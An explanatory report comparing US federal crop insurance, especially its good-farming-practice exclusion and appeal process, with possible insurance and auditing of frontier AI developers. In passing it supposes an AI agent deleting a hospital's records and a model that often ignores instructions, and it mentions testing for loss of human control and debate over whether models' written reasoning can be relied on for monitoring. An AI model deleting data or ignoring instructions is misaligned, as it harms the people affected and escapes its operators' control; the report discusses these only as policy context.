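# Federal crop insurance as a model for verifying and pricing the safety practices of frontier AI developers

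## How federal crop insurance works and what the comparison with AI claims

Federal crop insurance is a United States government programme that lets farmers insure a growing crop, or the revenue from it, against bad weather, pests, disease and, under the most common policies, falling prices. Private companies sell the policies. The government approves the terms and premium rates, pays more than half of the premium and takes on part of the risk. The programme dates from 1938. In 2019, the insured share of planted acres was above 90% for corn, soybeans and cotton and above 85% for wheat, according to *Federal Crop Insurance*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Rosch, 2021).

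A farmer who loses a crop through poor farming can also lose the insurance payment for it. This rule is the reason for comparing federal crop insurance with insurance for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An insurer might require a developer to undergo a safety audit to obtain a policy, keep it or collect under it, much as the crop insurer expects sound farming.

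The comparison with AI needs correcting because crop insurance mostly does not charge farmers less for being careful. Farmers declare broad kinds of practice, such as irrigated or organic, and Rosch notes that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) prices those differently. But nobody sets the premium by grading how well a farmer weeds and sprays. Skill affects the premium mostly through the farm's past yields, and poor practice matters mainly when the farmer makes a claim.

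Farmers, private insurers and the federal government share the work of crop insurance. The farmer chooses the crop, the type of policy and the level of cover, keeps the records, and pays the part of the premium that the subsidy doesn't cover. An approved insurance provider (AIP), a private company licensed to sell and service federal crop policies, signs the farmer up through an agent and adjusts the losses. The government's Federal Crop Insurance Corporation (FCIC) approves the policies and rates and reinsures the AIPs. The Risk Management Agency (RMA), part of USDA, runs the programme for the FCIC.

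This differs from an ordinary insurance market more than it may seem, because the company that checks on the farmer did not write the standard, does not set the price, and bears only part of the cost of a bad year. Under the FCIC's *Common Crop Insurance Policy (CCIP) Basic Provisions* (2026), the standard contract, an AIP cannot waive or vary the terms unless the policy allows it, must follow FCIC procedures when it adjusts a loss, and needs the FCIC's written consent to cancel. If the AIP becomes insolvent, the FCIC pays the claims. The government also covers part of the companies' running costs and shares their underwriting gains and losses, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm & Commodity Policy*.

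The FCIC's two *Nationwide Summary* reports (2026), for crop years 2025 and 2026, give the programme's size as of 7 September 2026. In the last row, an indemnity is the payment an insurer makes for a covered loss.

| | Crop year 2025 | Crop year 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Policies sold | 2.54 million | 3.10 million |
| Acres | 561 million | 571 million |
| Insured value | $159.3 billion | $166.5 billion |
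| Total premium | $16.8 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Subsidy (share of premium) | $10.6 billion (63%) | $13.0 billion (69%) |
| Indemnities | $11.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

RFD-TV's *Crop Insurance Participation Surges As Risk Management Needs Grow*, citing industry data, called the 2025 acreage a record, but that figure is misleading for the comparison with AI. About 319 million of those acres, mostly grazing and forage land, have insurance that pays when measured rainfall falls short, regardless of what happened on the farm, so no adjuster has to determine why a field failed. The comparison concerns the four main plans that pay based on a farm's own yield or revenue. These plans covered fewer acres in 2025, about 241 million, but accounted for some $131 billion of the $159 billion insured.

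### One policy through a season

A hypothetical farmer in Iowa has 500 acres of corn. The farm's yields are also invented, but the dates come from Iowa State University Extension and Outreach's *Important Crop Insurance Dates* and the rules come from the FCIC's standard contract.

The farmer must apply by 15 March, before planting. The AIP calculates the farm's approved yield by averaging four to ten years of annual yields, using the farm's own records where it has them. The farmer chooses a coverage level, usually between 50% and 85%. The production guarantee is the approved yield times the coverage level, and a harvest below it triggers a payment. A farm with an approved yield of 200 bushels an acre and 75% coverage has a guarantee of 150 bushels an acre.

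The farmer then has until 31 May to plant and still get the full guarantee. After planting, the farmer must file an acreage report by 15 July, stating how many acres were planted, when and on which land, the farmer's share of the crop, and the farming practice used (irrigated or not, for instance). This is the farmer's own account, and the contract holds the farmer to it. After the reporting date, the farmer can revise the details of planted land only with the AIP's consent, which the AIP can give only in narrow circumstances. If an error in the report made the insured amount too low, the farmer keeps the lower guarantee. The premium bill comes on or after 15 August.

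If drought damages a crop, the farmer must notify the AIP within 72 hours of first discovering the damage and keep caring for the crop. The farmer needs the AIP's consent to plough the crop under or abandon it, and the AIP won't consent until it has appraised what the field could still produce. It can also require the farmer to leave sample strips standing, ten feet wide and the full length of the rows. If the farmer gives notice late, the AIP treats the loss as uninsured unless it can still measure the loss accurately.

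The insurer then carries out loss adjustment, the inspection and calculation that establish the cause and size of a loss. The farmer bears much of the burden of proof, and must establish the total production and show that the loss occurred during the insurance period, that an insured cause produced it, and that the farmer complied with the whole policy. The AIP can ask for records and samples and can examine the farmer under oath. For a policy that covers only yield, the farmer must submit the claim within 60 days of the end of the insurance period. For Iowa corn, that period ends no later than 10 December. The AIP must pay within 30 days of reaching agreement with the farmer, or of the end of any dispute or investigation.

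If the field yields 120 bushels an acre, the shortfall is 30 bushels an acre. At an insured price of $4.50 a bushel, the indemnity is 30 × $4.50 × 500, or $67,500. But if the adjuster concludes that drought caused only 10 bushels of that shortfall and that weeds the farmer never controlled caused the other 20, the AIP counts those 20 bushels as if the farmer had harvested them. Crop insurers call this assigned production. It reduces the indemnity to $22,500 but doesn't change that year's premium.

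Most insured value is in revenue policies. These work the same way but set the guarantee in dollars, normally using the higher of a price fixed before planting and the price at harvest.

### Why the government runs it

Rosch describes these policies as "multiperil" because many causes can trigger payment, including hail, frost, drought, flood, insects and plant disease. Private companies have long sold cover against single perils such as hail, where the insurer needs evidence that the peril occurred. A multiperil insurer starts from a low yield, which neglect can cause as well as drought, so someone has to check whether the farmer's practices were responsible.

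Private firms tried to sell the broader cover. A Minneapolis company offered it in 1899 at 25 cents an acre, and later insurers found that such policies could lose a great deal of money, according to Government Executive's *Tracing the Roots of Crop Insurance* (1997). UW–Madison Extension's *A Brief History of Crop Insurance* records another round of attempts in the Dakotas and Montana in 1917. According to Rosch, the problem was that weather losses strike many farmers over a wide area at once. Most houses don't burn in a given year, so a fire insurer can use their owners' premiums to pay for the few that do. In a regional drought, nearly every policyholder claims together, and private insurers before 1938 could not fund those claims.

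Data were also scarce. Hamilton (2020), in *Crop Insurance and the New Deal Roots of Agricultural Financialization*, cites the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which one can measure and therefore insure, and uncertainty, which one cannot measure. Turning farm yields into measurable risk took a lot of labour. County supervisors collected yield figures field by field, and clerks in state offices audited them before anyone could build actuarial tables. Hamilton also reports that the programme's founders thought of it as social insurance and assumed that a private market in crop insurance was neither possible nor desirable.

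The 1938 scheme covered only wheat and did not involve private companies. Congress soon added other crops, but too few farmers joined to make the pool self-sustaining. After heavy disaster spending in the 1970s, the Federal Crop Insurance Act of 1980 introduced premium subsidies, extended insurance to more crops and places, and let private companies sell and service the policies. In 1994 Congress added catastrophic cover, a minimal policy for losses of more than half the expected yield, for which farmers pay a fee but no premium. For a time, it also required farmers to have crop insurance if they wanted other farm support. The Agricultural Risk Protection Act of 2000 set the modern schedule of subsidies. farmdoc daily (2025) quotes their statutory purpose as "encouraging the broadest possible participation of producers".

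The budget law of July 2025 went further in the same direction. It raised the subsidy rates for the basic ways of grouping insured land by 3 to 5 percentage points, the first such change since 2000, according to North Dakota State University (NDSU, 2025). *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Amendment* (Swanson, 2025), RMA's notice to insurers, also raised the subsidy on the Supplemental Coverage Option from 65% to 80% and gave similar add-ons the same rate. These add-ons mostly pay based on losses across a county or other area rather than the farmer's own loss. They account for nearly all the growth in policies between 2025 and 2026, very likely because of the new subsidy.

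### Moral hazard, adverse selection and whose loss it is

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it. A farmer whose corn has already dropped below its guarantee gains little this season from another fungicide spray, because the insurer pays for each further bushel lost. Similarly, an AI developer insured against security breaches might put off hiring people to watch for intruders. Crop insurers never cover the full value of the crop, and Rosch gives moral hazard as the reason. Partial coverage does most to encourage care while the harvest is still above the guarantee. Below the guarantee, the farmer bears little of any further loss, so the insurer has to rely on the threat of refusing to pay.

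Adverse selection is the tendency of higher-risk customers to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from lower-risk ones. A farmer who knows that the bottom field floods will want to insure it heavily, while a neighbour on higher ground may not bother. If the insurer charges both the average price, it loses money and raises the price, and more low-risk farmers leave. Similarly, a developer whose unpublished tests show that its next model often ignores instructions would have more reason to seek a large policy than a rival with better results, and an insurer reading only public documents could not tell the two apart. The crop programme limits adverse selection partly through deadlines, which stop farmers from waiting to see how the summer looks before buying. The subsidy also helps by keeping low-risk farmers in the programme. A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw also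 allows the FCIC or an AIP to reject an applicant if the FCIC finds the risk excessive.

First-party insurance covers the insured's own losses, and third-party insurance covers harm the insured does to others. Crop insurance is first-party, so it compensates farmers for their own lost crops. If a farmer's weedkiller drifts onto a neighbour's beans and ruins them, the federal policy does not pay the neighbour, and the farmer needs private liability cover for that. An AI developer could buy first-party cover for the income it loses when an attack shuts down its service, but a hospital whose records the developer's AI agent deleted would be making a third-party claim. A farmer who skimps on weeding puts their own crop at risk, whereas much of the concern about frontier AI is about harm to third parties, who have no say in the developer's precautions.

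### The argument in six premises

The case for carrying the crop insurance model over to frontier AI rests on six premises:

1. Experts agree on a standard of good practice.
2. An outsider can check that the insured party follows it.
3. After a loss, an investigator can tell whether poor practice caused it.
4. An insurer can price the effect of practice on losses.
5. Checking adds more care than moral hazard takes away.
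6. Whoever does the checking has a reason to be strict.

Not every version of the argument depends on all six. An insurer that considers a policyholder's practices only when deciding whether to pay a claim needs a standard, a way to check compliance, and an investigation after a loss. It does not need to know how much a given precaution lowers the chance of a loss. Crop insurance works mainly like this, which is why its premiums can largely ignore how well a farmer weeds. An insurer that offers audited developers a discount has a harder task, because it must estimate how much the audited practices reduce expected losses. The crop programme offers much less of a precedent for that than the comparison suggests.

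The premises about care and strictness matter in either version. An audit that is easy to pass could leave developers less careful than they would be without insurance, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may have reasons to make it easy. The AIP's position is also unusual, because it investigates the farmer's claim under rules it did not write, and the government pays part of the cost of any leniency.

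## Good farming practice: the rule and how disputes over it are decided

The first premise of the comparison with AI is that experts agree on a standard of good practice. Crop insurance has such a standard, though not as a written list of approved farming methods. Congress excluded losses caused by failing to follow good farming practices, the FCIC defined the term in one sentence, and RMA relies on agronomists to work out what it means for a particular crop on a particular kind of land.

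The exclusion addresses a real problem. According to *What Does “Good Farming Practices” Really Mean?* (2014), a post by the farm advocacy group National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, people have made feeble attempts at growing a crop only because they had heavily subsidised insurance on it.

The definition is part of the standard policy. The Risk Management Agency's *Good Farming Practice Determination Standards Handbook* (2024) repeats it and adds the procedure for applying it. The December 2024 edition covers the 2025 crop year and later ones until RMA replaces it. It is probably still in force, since the ten 2027 handbooks at the top of RMA's *General Handbooks* page in late November 2026 did not include a new edition, though one may still exist.

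Until May 2026, the policy's wording, including this definition, was also federal regulation. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Removal of Regulatory Overreach and Federal Crop Insurance Policy Provisions* (2026) removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations, on the grounds that a crop policy is a contract and that rulemaking delayed updates. RMA now publishes the text on its website, so the FCIC can presumably change the definition faster.

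### The definition clause by clause

To count as a good farming practice, a production method must allow the insured crop to make "normal progress toward maturity" and to produce at least the yield used to set the guarantee. Agricultural experts must also generally recognise that the method does this in the area.

"Production methods" covers anything from ground preparation to harvest that could affect the amount or quality of the crop. For perennials such as fruit trees, the period starts after the previous year's harvest. The test is the yield a method would normally allow, so a farmer who tended a crop well still passes if hail flattens it.

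The farmer's methods must be capable of producing the approved yield, the figure from which the lower guaranteed yield is calculated. On a farm with an approved yield of 180 bushels an acre and 75% coverage, the methods must be able to produce 180 bushels, even though the insurer pays nothing until the harvest falls below 135. The required yield is lower if the farmer plants late. Each farm has its own approved yield, so in principle a fertiliser rate that is adequate on a 120-bushel farm could be too low on a 200-bushel one.

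The policy counts a method as "generally recognized" only if experts are aware of it and there is "no genuine dispute" among them about whether it meets the maturity and yield tests. Even an effective method therefore fails if no expert has heard of it.

The "area" is the surrounding land with similar geography, topography, soils and climate, and its boundaries need not match those of a county or state. Sowing corn straight into newly ploughed grassland might be sensible in an area with plentiful rain but reckless in a drier one.

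Agronomists who disagree about a method under this definition are all judging whether it can produce a known number of bushels. An insurer that borrowed the rule for AI developers would need an equivalent of the approved yield as well as a group of experts.

### Who counts as an expert

An AIP cannot rely on its own adjuster's opinion of a farmer's methods. It needs the opinion of at least one agricultural expert, either in published material or in a written opinion for the case. The Risk Management Agency has approved these groups in advance:

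- staff of the Cooperative Extension Service (the farm advisory network based at state universities), of USDA's National Institute of Food and Agriculture, and of university agriculture departments
- agronomists, crop advisers, crop consultants, horticulturists and arborists who hold certain professional certifications
- employees of the Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS), USDA's soil and water conservation agency, whom it has certified to judge cover crops
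- for organic crops, also staff of two sustainable-farming information and research programmes, and the agents whom USDA accredits to certify organic farms.

RMA can approve other people as experts case by case. Every expert's work must relate to the specific crop and practice in that region, so a professor who studies irrigated cotton would not qualify to judge unirrigated wheat.

Nobody with a personal or financial interest in the farmer or the crop qualifies as an agricultural expert. RMA counts a consulting contract with the farmer as a financial interest and being a neighbour as a personal one. Anyone who writes an opinion for a case must also declare that they have no family, business or other relationship with the farmer, the AIP, the agent or the adjuster. They can take a fee for writing it.

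The handbook is not entirely consistent on this. In another passage, RMA requires a second expert when the first has advised the farmer, sold the farmer supplies or is related to the farmer. That requirement would be unnecessary if the first opinion didn't count at all. RMA also requires a second expert when no published material supports a written opinion.

### Proof, cost and conflicting opinions

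The farmer must show that the practice was a good one. The AIP can ask for receipts, farm records, third-party confirmation and, for organic crops, the organic plan. But the AIP must also describe precisely which methods held the crop back, document the finding, and tell the farmer what a good practice would have been. RMA suggests photographing neighbouring fields for comparison.

The Risk Management Agency does not let AIPs consider economic conditions when they decide whether a method is good or whether a farmer had an excuse for not following it. A farmer who could not afford a recommended treatment therefore gets no allowance for that. The rule is hard on farmers who are short of cash, but without it the insurer would in effect be covering money troubles as well as weather, and a farmer could skip a spray whenever crop prices made it look like poor value.

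Read literally, the words "no genuine dispute" would allow one dissenting agronomist to sink a farmer's method. RMA avoids this by listing circumstances for the AIP to consider when experts or publications conflict:

- Experts in the area have long agreed that the practice is good on land like the farmer's, and only a minority disagree.
- The farmer, or others in a similar position, can prove that they have used the method in the same way for a long time and obtained at least the yield behind the guarantee.
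- The opposing opinion is more general than the one the farmer relies on.
- The opposing expert has less directly relevant experience.
- The opposing opinion has weaker scientific or practical evidence behind it.

The AIP can also consider anything else that would lead a reasonable person to trust one opinion over another. All five listed circumstances help farmers, but mainly those who already have an expert or a publication supporting them.

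### The appeal route and its deadlines

| Stage | Who decides | Deadline for the farmer to ask | Time allowed for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The AIP | None | None set in the handbook |
| Determination | RMA regional office | 30 days after the AIP's decision | 60 days from receiving the complete file |
| Reconsideration (optional) | RMA's Deputy Administrator for Insurance Services | 30 days after receiving the determination | 60 days from accepting the request |
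| Lawsuit against the FCIC | Federal district court where the land lies | One year after the latest RMA decision | None |

An AIP can question a farmer's practices after a field inspection during the season, while adjusting a loss, or because an RMA compliance office has asked for a review. A farmer who disputes the AIP's decision requests a determination through the AIP, which must notify the RMA regional office within five business days and then upload the full file within ten.

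RMA first checks the AIP's decision letter. If the letter doesn't identify the practice at fault or explain the evidence, RMA tells the AIP to correct and reissue it within ten business days, and the farmer gets another 30 days to appeal. Once RMA accepts the case, the farmer has ten days to add documents, and the regional office can allow up to 20 more days. The office's staff can also look for expert opinions and publications that neither side cited.

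The farmer needs to submit all the evidence at this point, because the reconsideration normally covers only the existing record. Even if RMA grants no extensions, the AIP's paperwork and the two RMA reviews can take nearly five months, not counting the 30 days the farmer has to make each request. The outcome applies to everyone with a share in the crop, so a landlord who takes part of the harvest as rent can lose money because a tenant failed to control weeds.

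The handbook counts the first 30 days from the day the farmer receives the AIP's decision, but the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's newest policy counts them from the postmark. That policy takes effect in crop year 2027 or 2028, depending on the crop (Flournoy, *Crop Insurance Policy Changes Effective for the 2027 and Succeeding Crop Years*, an RMA notice). The policy takes precedence over the handbook, so a farmer should count from the postmark.

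A farmer who still disagrees can sue the FCIC but not the AIP. The farmer can sue without first seeking reconsideration, but must have a determination from RMA. The court can overturn RMA's decision only if it finds the decision "arbitrary or capricious". Under this test, the judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and based its conclusion on evidence, and does not decide afresh whether the farmer's method was good. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, adds that a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency itself gave.

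Before this informal review existed, arbitrators and courts settled these disputes. Congress required the review in the 2000 Act, and the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *General Administrative Regulations, Subpart J* (2003) introduced it as a much cheaper alternative. The FCIC could not estimate the savings because it didn't know how many cases there had been. Having one agency judge farming methods should also make it less likely that two arbitrators reach opposite conclusions about the same practice in the same county.

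### Was the method good, was it used, and what did it cost?

RMA reviews only part of what a farmer might dispute. The rule separates three questions:

| Question | Who decides first | Where the farmer can take a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Was the method a good one? | The AIP | RMA, then federal court |
| Did the farmer use it? | The AIP | Mediation or arbitration with the AIP |
| How much of the loss did poor practice cause? | The AIP | Mediation or arbitration with the AIP |

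A farm with an approved yield of 180 bushels an acre and 75% coverage has a guarantee of 135 bushels an acre. If the farmer harvests 100 bushels an acre in a drought year, the shortfall is 35 bushels. At an insured price of $4.50 a bushel, the indemnity is 35 × $4.50, or $157.50 an acre.

If the AIP attributes 20 bushels of the loss to poor weed control, it counts them as harvested, which reduces the shortfall to 15 bushels and the indemnity to $67.50 an acre.

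If the farmer argues that good practice in the area calls for only one herbicide application, RMA can review the question because it concerns the method. If the farmer says that there were two applications and the AIP recorded only one, the dispute is about what happened in the field and belongs in arbitration, where the spraying receipts would matter. The farmer might also concede the poor weed control but argue that it reduced the harvest by only five bushels. An arbitrator who agreed would treat the harvest as 105 bushels, and the indemnity would be $135. The farmer must demand arbitration within a year of the AIP's decision and can pursue it alongside the RMA review.

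The whole $90 reduction comes out of the indemnity. The farmer in the example lost 80 bushels, measured against the approved yield, and would have borne the first 45 in any case. The AIP calculates the payment as if drought were the only problem, rather than spreading the 20 bushels lost to weeds across all 80. The farmer therefore receives the same $67.50 as a neighbour who controlled the weeds and harvested 120 bushels, but the neighbour has 20 more bushels to sell. If the AIP assigned 35 bushels or more to the weeds, the farmer would receive nothing.

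The first two questions are harder to separate in practice. The Risk Management Agency (RMA) will not rule on "whether or not a production method was used", or on whether a cause of loss affected a production method. Yet in its template for a determination letter, RMA considers whether the farmer applied adequate herbicide "in a timely manner", which depends on what the farmer did as well as on what good practice is. The farmer in the template argues that rain and wind delayed the weed control, and RMA rejects the argument. A farmer who says the weather kept them out of the field could therefore have trouble finding out which forum should hear the argument.

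Disputes about what a policy term means follow a separate process, in which either side can ask the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation (FCIC) for an interpretation and the FCIC has 90 days to reply. Before May 2026, the FCIC treated many of these interpretations as binding on everyone in the programme and on judges. The FCIC says each interpretation now binds only the party that asked for it.

### Cover crops, organic farms and new methods

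Farmers grow cover crops mainly to protect or improve the soil, often between two cash crops. A cover crop can also use water that the next crop needs, particularly if the farmer lets it grow too long. In 2014 the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition complained that some ways of using cover crops still fell outside the definition of good farming practice. A farmer who followed sound conservation advice could therefore put an insurance payment at risk.

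The Risk Management Agency (RMA) changed its position in 2019, when its *Good Farming Practice Determination Standards Handbook* added a section on cover crops and named the Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS) as a source of experts. Under the current edition, growing a cover crop counts as good farming practice if the farmer terminates it in accordance with NRCS guidelines. A farmer may depart from the guidelines with expert support, and RMA recommends giving that evidence to the approved insurance provider (AIP) by the acreage reporting date, before anyone knows whether the crop will fail. These rules protect the farmer's indemnity and are separate from any premium discount.

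The coalition had also asked USDA to accept every NRCS conservation practice automatically. RMA later did so, and an announcement in Agri Marketing presented the change as confirming how the rules had worked in practice for years. The crop programme now accepts NRCS standards as meeting its own test, although NRCS writes them for a different purpose, to conserve soil, water and other natural resources.

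The coalition successfully lobbied for a provision in the 2000 Act that made sustainable and organic methods eligible as good farming practices. Experts in organic farming can now judge an organic farm's methods, and the farmer does not fail simply for refusing to use synthetic weedkiller. The definition was more generous in one respect in 2014, when it accepted any organic practice "contained in the organic plan", the written plan that a farmer agrees with a certifying agent. The current definition does not mention the plan and relies on what experts recognise.

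Organic cover comes closest in the programme to making an audit a condition of cover. Under the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's policy, a farmer who insures fully organic land at organic terms must have a certificate from an accredited certifying agent, or have applied for one in writing, by the acreage reporting date. If the farmer has a loss and still has no certificate when the AIP finalises the claim, the AIP insures the land only under whatever practice the land qualifies for. If the agent revokes a certificate partway through the season, the land stays insured as organic, but the policy does not cover losses caused by breaking the organic standards.

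It is harder to get a new method accepted as good farming practice. If no published material supports it, RMA requires at least two experts to specifically endorse it as meeting the standard. A long record of good yields would help in a dispute between experts, but a new method doesn't have one. Before using the method, the farmer can ask the AIP to check with the FCIC, which is safer than waiting for a claim. But RMA won't consider hypothetical situations, so the farmer would need a definite plan for a particular crop and field.

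### Two determinations in court

*Jagers v. Federal Crop Insurance Corporation* concerned corn that farmers in Baca County, Colorado, planted in 2008 on newly broken, unirrigated land. McKay (2014), writing for the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, explained that the agency denied coverage because the farmers had not first left the land fallow, meaning unplanted for a time so that dry soil can store moisture.

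RMA had been investigating abuse of the programme in Baca County and researching good practice there, according to the National Agricultural Law Center (2014). The farmers argued that the agency had decided the result in advance, out of bias and other improper motives, and had not followed its own procedures. The court upheld the determination. The farmers lost all cover for the crop, a much heavier penalty than a few bushels of assigned production. RMA's work in the county also shows that the standard for an area can develop during an investigation, and the farmers had some reason to be uncomfortable with that.

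In a more recent Texas case, a peanut and cotton farmer named Miller blamed wind damage and said bad weather had interfered with irrigation and weed control. Many other farmers in the same counties received payments for weather losses. RMA nevertheless concluded that poor management was the main cause. The agency found inadequate weed control, too little irrigation at critical times, too few peanut seeds and a crop rotation that departed from Texas guidance, according to Property Insurance Coverage Law, a law-firm blog.

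Miller argued to the Fifth Circuit that the agency had ignored relevant factors and improperly disregarded expert opinion. According to Property Insurance Coverage Law, the court answered that the agency may choose between experts if it explains why. A well-qualified expert therefore doesn't guarantee that a farmer will win in court. Farmers have a better chance of winning a dispute between agronomists earlier, when the AIP and RMA are deciding the matter.

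### Whether the rule favours conventional farming

Critics of the rule can cite the years when some cover-crop methods did not count as good farming practice. If a farmer's payment depends on using methods that experts already recognise, trying a better one can be riskier than doing what everyone else does.

The FCIC anticipated part of this criticism. In 2003 it dropped the words "widely used" from the definition because common usage was "not a useful measure" of whether a practice was acceptable. It said the proper question was whether experts generally recognised a practice as agronomically sound, and called this an objective standard that courts had developed. A method that only a few farmers use can therefore qualify.

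That is a good answer to the claim that the rule just enforces what most farmers do, but it doesn't help much with new methods. Experts can't recognise a method until someone has studied it, and universities have less reason to run trials for a minor crop or a small growing area. A method that gives up a little yield each year to improve the soil may also fail the yield test, even if every agronomist in the state thinks it wise, unless NRCS has adopted it as a conservation practice.

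The insurer does have a reason to be cautious about new methods, because it bases the guarantee on past yields. Those yields came from past methods and are a weaker guide to what a field will produce under an untried one. The rule also leaves some room for experiment. If a farmer tries a new planting method and drought then destroys the crop, the AIP should assign only the bushels lost to the method and pay for the rest of the insured loss. The farmer has less protection if the adjuster can't tell how much of the loss each one caused, or if the AIP treats the whole crop as uninsurable, as happened in Baca County.

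## Whether frontier AI has an agreed standard of good practice

Under the farm rule, experts must know of a production method, agree about it, consider it suitable for the area and expect it to produce the approved yield. Frontier AI developers can draw on several written standards, which largely list the same topics for a safety plan to cover. But none sets a figure for how safe a model has to be, so developers have no equivalent of the approved yield.

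### The candidate standards

Most of the leading developers have written their own safety frameworks, which name the dangers they will test a model for and the safeguards they will add if it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is on the third version of its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes that version as the most comprehensive so far. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework, whose thresholds Google chose itself, to one model. The report covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.

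The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the same four dangers. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and signing is voluntary. Signatories must assess the four dangers, protect their models from theft, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and normally bring in outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code is the most prescriptive of the candidates, but developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

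California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report certain incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The framework must cover set topics, such as how the developer secures unreleased models, but the developer decides what to do about each. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says developers have this discretion because they hold much of the technical expertise.

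The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

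The remaining candidates are management standards, which apply to any organisation that builds or uses AI. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and deal with them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, requires a documented system for managing AI, which an outside auditor can certify. Google (2025) reported certification for its Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace. Certification is evidence that a company has an orderly process, but it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

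| Standard | Who decides the practices | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer | Began as voluntary; state laws now require large developers to publish one |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Partly the code, partly the developer | Voluntary to sign; the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying legal duties date from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Mostly the developer | In force since January 2026 |
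| RAISE Act | Mostly the developer | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| NIST framework | The organisation using it | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, within a required management process | Voluntary; auditors can certify it |

The United States has no federal standard of good practice for frontier AI. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that it has opposed states' attempts to do so. Crop insurance, by contrast, has a single national definition of good practice and a single agency to interpret it.

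### Applying the farm definition

AI researchers know of the main safety methods, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring what it does. But developers keep some methods secret, and these would fail crop insurance's test of good farming practice because no outside expert could recognise them.

Even the developer may not know which part of its own process makes a model safe. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, most safety-related properties of its Gemini models seem to come from the initial training on a large body of data and from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Later reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good results, seemed to matter less.

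When agronomists disagree about a farming method, a long record of past agreement and use helps support it. AI methods rarely have such a record, and expert opinion about them can change quickly. Shah and Farquhar (2026) summarize nearly two years of safety research at Google DeepMind in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They think their team helped move the field away from the view that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful. If an insurer had written the older view into a three-year policy, the standard would have been outdated before the policy expired.

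The AI counterpart of the "area" is probably the model and its setting, meaning how capable the model is, what tools it can use and who has access to it. A filter that suits a chatbot may be useless for an agent that can run its own code. The Google DeepMind researchers warned that their finding about training stages might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. The Risk Management Agency (RMA) can rely on conservation standards that each field office of the Natural Resources Conservation Service adapts to its own district. The district's soil will change little by next year, but a developer may replace its model within months.

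The yield test is the hardest to apply to frontier AI. An agronomist can say whether a given fertiliser rate will normally produce a farm's approved yield. SB 53 defines the disasters it aims to prevent, which The New Republic summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify how unlikely such a disaster has to be. If a developer's safeguards reduced the annual chance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, an insurer could not determine from the law whether that was enough.

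Developers can't calculate those chances confidently either. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Google uses them mainly to prioritize scenarios.

A developer's clean record would not make up for the lack of an agreed standard. A farm produces a harvest figure every year, but a developer with a one-in-100 chance of causing a disaster each year would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10). A developer with a one-in-1,000 chance each year would have about a 99% chance. Ten years without a disaster would therefore give an insurer very little evidence about which of the two developers it was insuring.

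An insurer could instead set a target for something measurable, such as how long skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards. Developers already run tests of this kind, and the Argon report has sections on how well its safeguards withstand attack. But nobody knows how many extra hours of resistance it takes to halve the chance of a disaster, whereas an agronomist can at least estimate how many bushels a second herbicide application will save.

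The crop programme has a precedent for defining good practice without a yield figure. RMA's separate definition for nursery plants requires growers to use practices "generally in use in the area" that let plants progress normally towards a saleable stage. Experts must also recognise the practices as compatible with nursery production and the local weather. An AI insurer could similarly check whether a developer did what its peers do. This would identify a careless developer, but would not help if every developer took the same inadequate precautions.

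### Which practices experts agree on

Agreement varies a great deal from one practice to another.

| Agreement | Practice | Reason for placing it here |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly agreed | Protecting private model weights from theft | A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and computer security already offers tested controls |
| Broadly agreed | Reporting serious incidents | The EU code and all three state laws include it |
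| Broadly agreed | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Leading developers did this before the law required it |
| Agreed in aim but not in method | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Developers test for similar dangers with different tests and thresholds |
| Agreed in aim but not in method | Testing by outsiders | Developers accept it in principle but differ on access and timing |
| Disputed | Relying on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour | Researchers disagree about how well it reflects what the model is doing, and for how long it will |
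| Disputed | Banning release above a fixed level of risk | New York's legislature passed a ban and the final law left it out |
| Disputed | Publishing model weights | Supporters value open research and competition; critics point out that nobody can recall a published model |

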